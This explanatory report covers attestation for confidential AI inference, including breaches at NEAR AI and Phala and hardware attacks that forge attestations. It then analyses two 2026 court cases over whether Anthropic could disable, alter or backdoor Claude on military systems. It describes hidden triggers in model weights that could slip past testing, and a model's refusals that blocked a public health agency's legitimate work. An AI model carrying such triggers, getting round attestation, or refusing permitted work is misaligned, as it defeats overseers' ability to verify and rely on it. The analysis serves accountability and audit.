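In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google server it uses. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation relies on keys from at least two independent companies, so one dishonest chip maker shouldn't be able to deceive a device alone. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google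 and Apple built open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Confidential AI services in 2026

Businesses can now buy similar protection elsewhere. The Canadian AI company Cohere added it to its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), each answer comes with an attestation report. Intel's Trust Authority keeps a register of approved measurements and compares them with the server's when the server starts. Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens for every request or only at startup. Cohere plans to publish the source code of its full serving software. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a service of its own.

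Smaller providers have used protected hardware for longer, and their experience shows how it can fail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts two incidents from that month. In the first, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which sells only services on protected hardware. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

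The other incident happened at NEAR AI, where the protection was on and the hardware worked as intended. The approved software included SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang's administrative functions, including one that updates a model's weights, are supposed to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker reached one of these functions through a second flaw and ran malicious code. Attestation couldn't have prevented this, because the vulnerable program was on the approved list.

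A volunteer review by teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reported in August that the functions needed no password, but it missed the two steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a flaw in the encryption of another service, Venice, that could have let an insider read customers' answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on.

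Sometimes the operator's access is part of the approved software. *Is private inference real yet?* gave its lowest rating to Phala's models on the Redpill service because every one started with software that let the operator log in. The attestation correctly identified this software, so a customer who only checked that the measurement matched would have approved it. The paper rated another provider, Tinfoil, one stage higher after an audit found that its operator could not change any setting that affected the path of the prompt.

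### Who can still change each service

| Service | Who can approve new software | Whose hardware keys customers have to trust | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's servers | Apple | Apple's | The public log, the compiled software and some source code |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers | Apple | Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's, with at least two needed for sensitive parts | The log, the compiled software, open-source host software and the list of servers |
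| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere, with Intel and Nvidia for their own parts | Nvidia's, and either Intel's or AMD's | Attestation reports, and later the serving software's source code |
| NEAR AI and Phala | Each provider | Those of the chip makers, such as Intel and Nvidia | Attestation evidence and open-source code |

In each case, an ordinary engineer at the data centre has much less power than at a conventional host. The people who approve releases matter more, because their decisions can change every server's answers. Someone who can edit the approved list can admit a new model or system prompt, and the attestation will still pass. The publisher of the customer's software can change how that software checks attestations. Apple has all these powers over Private Cloud Compute, since it both approves the server software and writes the phone's software.

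A chip maker holds the root key that certifies the keys in its chips, so it could certify a key for a fake chip and use that key to sign a false measurement. A government might order it to do so. The maker would still need a way to get the customer's questions to the fake server, such as help from the host. Independent keys from a second company and a list of known servers both make this harder.

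The public log makes some secret orders harder to carry out. If a government ordered Apple to run altered software on its servers, Apple would have to log the new version before users' devices would accept it. Outsiders might not understand the change until they could inspect the software, but they would know a new version existed. A secret order to alter the checking software on one person's phone would be harder to detect.

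### Attacks on protected hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that weakened the case for trusting the hardware. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail, published in October, worked on newer servers with DDR5. In each attack, the researchers placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The equipment cost less than $1,000 for TEE.fail and about $50 for Battering RAM.

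WireTap and TEE.fail exploited how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, so someone who watches the memory traffic can gradually work out what it means. The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with all current security updates. Someone with such a key can sign a false measurement. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke GPU attestation, because Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the processor's. The researchers ran AI work outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's check.

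Intel (2025) replied that its protection is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD took a similar position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. That is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, who can't insert a circuit board into a server. It is less reassuring to a customer who wants protection from the host, because the host owns the server and employs the people who can open it.

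An attacker may not need to enter the data centre. A signature from a genuine chip doesn't show where the chip is, so someone could extract a key from a server bought second-hand and use it to vouch for a machine elsewhere. Apple's list of the servers it uses could stop this, because the second-hand server wouldn't be on it. Chipmakers can also revoke a stolen key, but only once they know about the theft.

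Some flaws can be exploited without opening the server. Unmitigated Risk lists one that Google disclosed in February 2025. AMD processors used a weak hash to check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, so an administrator of the server could load microcode that AMD had never approved. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, published StackWarp, which let an administrator of an AMD server interfere with protected programs. AMD issued fixes for both.

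### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptographers are working on methods that don't depend on a chip maker's honesty. With homomorphic encryption, a host can run a model on an encrypted question without seeing the question or the answer. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites one system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes. The encryption wouldn't by itself show which model had answered.

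Zero-knowledge proofs address that problem. The host publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then proves that an answer came from those weights without revealing them. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. That is too slow for a chatbot, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers. If the host had to save the data needed for each proof before knowing which answers the auditor would choose, it would risk discovery whenever it used a different model. A trigger would also survive this check, because it is part of the weights.

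Both attestation and mathematical proof depend on cryptography that nobody can break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, they describe the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public, but do not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

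Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings affect attestation. Intel's and AMD's current attestations use elliptic-curve signatures, an older method that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace, but the statement doesn't reveal whether this method is among those with weaknesses. Anyone who learned to forge these signatures could produce a valid-looking attestation for any software. Rewriting an old log would still be risky, because anyone with an earlier root could notice the change as long as the hash function remained secure.

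A publisher can start signing models with a new method fairly quickly, but keys built into a chip are harder to replace. An auditor should therefore record which signature method each part of the system uses, and whether its owner can replace that method with an update.

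## How did two US courts judge whether a developer still controlled its model?

Courts usually have to decide who controls a system without cryptographic proof. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the US Department of Defense's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had claimed among other things that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Most of the evidence on that point was sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives. The government did not rebut them and later stopped relying on the claim, but it still won one of the two cases.

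### The restrictions and the designation

Anthropic supplies the Defense Department with Claude Gov, its models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. The terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike on its own. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

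The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department formalised it on 3 March under two different statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Its reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

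The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration covered only the risk from new versions of the model. In a later filing, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

### What the sworn evidence covered

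Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes how Claude reaches the department's systems. Anthropic hands a model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further role in the deployment. The model's weights don't change with use. Anthropic can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect an answer.

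Anthropic also can't patch a deployed model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before a new model goes into use, the cloud provider and the department each test it with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

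This account contradicts Michael's memo on several points. For instance, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, which can't happen if Anthropic can't reach the model. But the account comes from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work, and no independent expert examined the machines for the court. Lin decided the case on summary judgment, a procedure for cases with no real dispute about the important facts. Under its rules, a bare assertion like the one in Michael's memo can't defeat a detailed sworn statement. "Undisputed" therefore means that the other side offered no contrary evidence, which is a lower standard than verification.

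The government's silence is still fairly good evidence. It had strong reason to contradict the declarations and could have done so, since the models run on its own systems and those of its contractors. The department had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers never claimed the audit had found anything. They even cited one of Anthropic's declarations for its description of the testing.

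The declarations have limits that the case didn't require anyone to examine. Executives can swear only to what they know, and they may not know about something an employee secretly did during training. Their account of access also covers only models on the department's systems. Anthropic controlled ordinary customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could switch off both models for those customers in June.

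### Four kinds of power

The government's filings described several powers, sometimes in the same sentence, and the evidence affected each of them differently.

| Alleged power | What the record showed | Did the evidence exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a deployed model | Anthropic swore that it had none, and the government stopped claiming otherwise | Yes, for Anthropic's own access to the department's systems |
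| Changes through future versions | The department tests each version and decides whether to install it | Only in part: Anthropic can't install a version alone, but might get a hidden change past the tests |
| Behaviour trained in before delivery | Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and nobody produced evidence of hidden behaviour | No |
| Refusal under the contract | Anthropic prohibited two uses but couldn't enforce the ban technically | No, but this power can't change an answer |

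Because the department must approve new versions, Anthropic has only joint control over replacing the model. This protects the department well against changes its testers can recognise. But if a version contained a hidden trigger, the department would be approving it without knowing what it was approving. The department could avoid this danger by keeping its current version, but it would then miss later improvements.

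On trained-in behaviour, Lin noted that the department tests each model on the scenarios it plans to use, and that the government had offered nothing to show that such tests would miss a vulnerability. That was enough to decide the legal question because the government had to support its own claim, but an auditor would need more evidence, since ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor in the weights. Lin did not find that hidden changes were impossible. She wrote that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the concern was not specific to Anthropic.

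Open refusals are much easier to test for than triggers. If the department tried 300 random prompts from its planned work and Claude refused none of them, it could be 95% confident that the refusal rate for such work was below 1%, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. The test would be weak evidence about situations unlike any of the 300. Anthropic also trains Claude on general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against harm, and it's harder to predict how a general principle will apply in a new situation than how a specific ban will.

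Both courts discussed real refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the limits were malicious. But the episode shows that a model's built-in limits can obstruct a government user even when nobody intends to interfere.

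The contractual ban worked differently, because the contract had no effect on how Claude behaved. Anthropic couldn't see what the department was doing and had no technical means of stopping it. It could presumably have sued over a breach or declined to supply the next model. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception in real time. His memo described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A commander who obeyed the contract might have had to wait for an answer, but the model would have kept working if the commander ignored the contract.

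### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

The 2010 statute Lin applied defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering secret acts such as hacking or planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the government had no specific reason to expect sabotage from the company. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly or asking awkward questions, even if the department stops trusting it.

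She also found that the designation did not follow the required procedure. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated the conclusion without discussing any measures. The risk assessment was supposed to come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael.

Lin ruled that the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order for military contractors to cut all ties with the company were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. As evidence, she cited the government's own conduct, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant that the company was essential to national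 security. The day after signing the designation, the department was still negotiating, and Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

### Why the appeals court ruled for the government

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the second statute, passed in 2018. On 25 September the court upheld the department's decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

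The opinion's opening summary gives three reasons for finding that Claude posed a risk the statute covers, none of which depends on Anthropic being able to access a model after delivery. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent actions the company does not want. Second, these restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

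The record contains few details about that last dispute. According to Lin's order, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software supplier about the use of Claude. The record doesn't show whether the concern was about the model's ability, the law or ethics. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. A planner who heard about the conversation might still have wondered how the company would respond next time.

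The wording of the 2018 statute helps explain the result. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The government doesn't have to call the supplier an adversary. Anthropic's own description of Claude comes close to meeting the definition if "manipulate" includes openly training a model to refuse, but it is much weaker evidence if the word implies some malice, as "sabotage" does. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued for the narrower reading, describing the statute as a defence against intentional sabotage by hostile actors.

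Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over this definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but the summary probably omits a "not", since that view would have supported the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. There, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

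The different statutes only partly explain the courts' disagreement. On free speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin thought the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the appeals court thought the department was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term it considered essential. The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The 2018 statute allows the department to delay notice in an urgent case, and the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a later opportunity to contest the decision. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

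Lin was also reviewing much broader measures, including a government-wide ban. The appeals court had to decide only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, citing their reluctance to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

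On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected that the ruling gives the secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

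### How much trust should count

At a hearing before Lin in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", in a passage quoted by Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Opacity is a reason to worry about every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. But opacity also makes a supplier's intentions more important, because a customer who can't inspect a product has to rely more on the people who made it. A rough formula for the risk of secret interference is

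$$R = a\,w\,(1-d)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the supplier is able to make the change and 0 if it isn't, $w$ is the probability that it would try, and $d$ is the probability that the customer would catch the change in time. If the sworn evidence is right, $a$ is 0 for remote access, so distrust of Anthropic adds nothing to that risk. For hidden behaviour trained into the next version, $a$ is 1 for every developer. Suppose testing catches half of all attempts. If the department's estimate of $w$ rises from 0.1% to 1%, the risk rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. The department could therefore reasonably treat two suppliers with identical technical access differently, as long as it had good grounds for its estimates of $w$.

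The government's grounds in this case were weak. It relied mainly on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, the company's statements to the press and the question about the operation. A company planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The government also argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever the contract said. If so, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the danger, and it is hard to see why refusing was evidence of it.

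The appeals court's reasons suggest a different kind of distrust. A customer who doesn't suspect sabotage, and even believes the supplier is completely honest, may still doubt that the product will do everything the customer needs. Thayer (2026), who backed the government in the appeal, criticises Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

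That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic has never disputed the department's right to do so. It is less clearly a reason to apply a supply chain risk law, which also bars the company from other contractors' work for the department. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so if an unwelcome refusal is enough, the department could probably designate any of them. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

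### What a control inventory would have added

Lin found nothing in the department's record that explained, even in outline, how Anthropic could disable Claude or use a backdoor. An independent control inventory made before March would have covered this first. An auditor could have isolated one server, as Ruter did with its buses, and checked that its weights matched the version the department had approved. The department would then have learned before the designation, rather than from a later lawsuit, whether there was any sign of remote access.

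The inventory would also have covered parties that neither side had reason to discuss. The case was about Anthropic's powers, so the order contains little about who else could change Claude's answers on a military system. The department's own administrators, the main contractor and the cloud provider may all be able to edit the system prompt or replace the weights. The inventory would also have listed who publishes updates to the monitor that scores prompts, and who receives the scores. The order doesn't name the cloud providers. Anthropic discloses in its appeal brief that Amazon Web Services and Google each own at least 10% of the company. If either hosts Claude for the department, an auditor would want to know whether that investment gives Anthropic or the host any influence over the other.

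The most useful addition might have been the same inventory for the department's other AI suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many of them had never raised such concerns. If a rival could log in to its deployed models and Anthropic couldn't, the department would have been replacing Anthropic with a supplier that had more control. If the inventories matched, everyone would have known from the start that the dispute was about trust and contract terms.

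An inventory would have helped with the legal test too, because both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The department could have used each entry to identify a measure to consider. For future versions, that might be a longer test period or a second person's approval. For open refusals, the department could have tested Claude on its planned missions and kept another supplier's model ready. Hegseth might have rejected all of these measures, but he would have had to give reasons a court could examine.

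The judges could not have used any inventory to decide whether "manipulate" covers an open refusal, or whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. An inventory also could not have ruled out a hidden trigger in Claude, and an honest auditor would have recorded that limitation for Anthropic and every other developer on the list.
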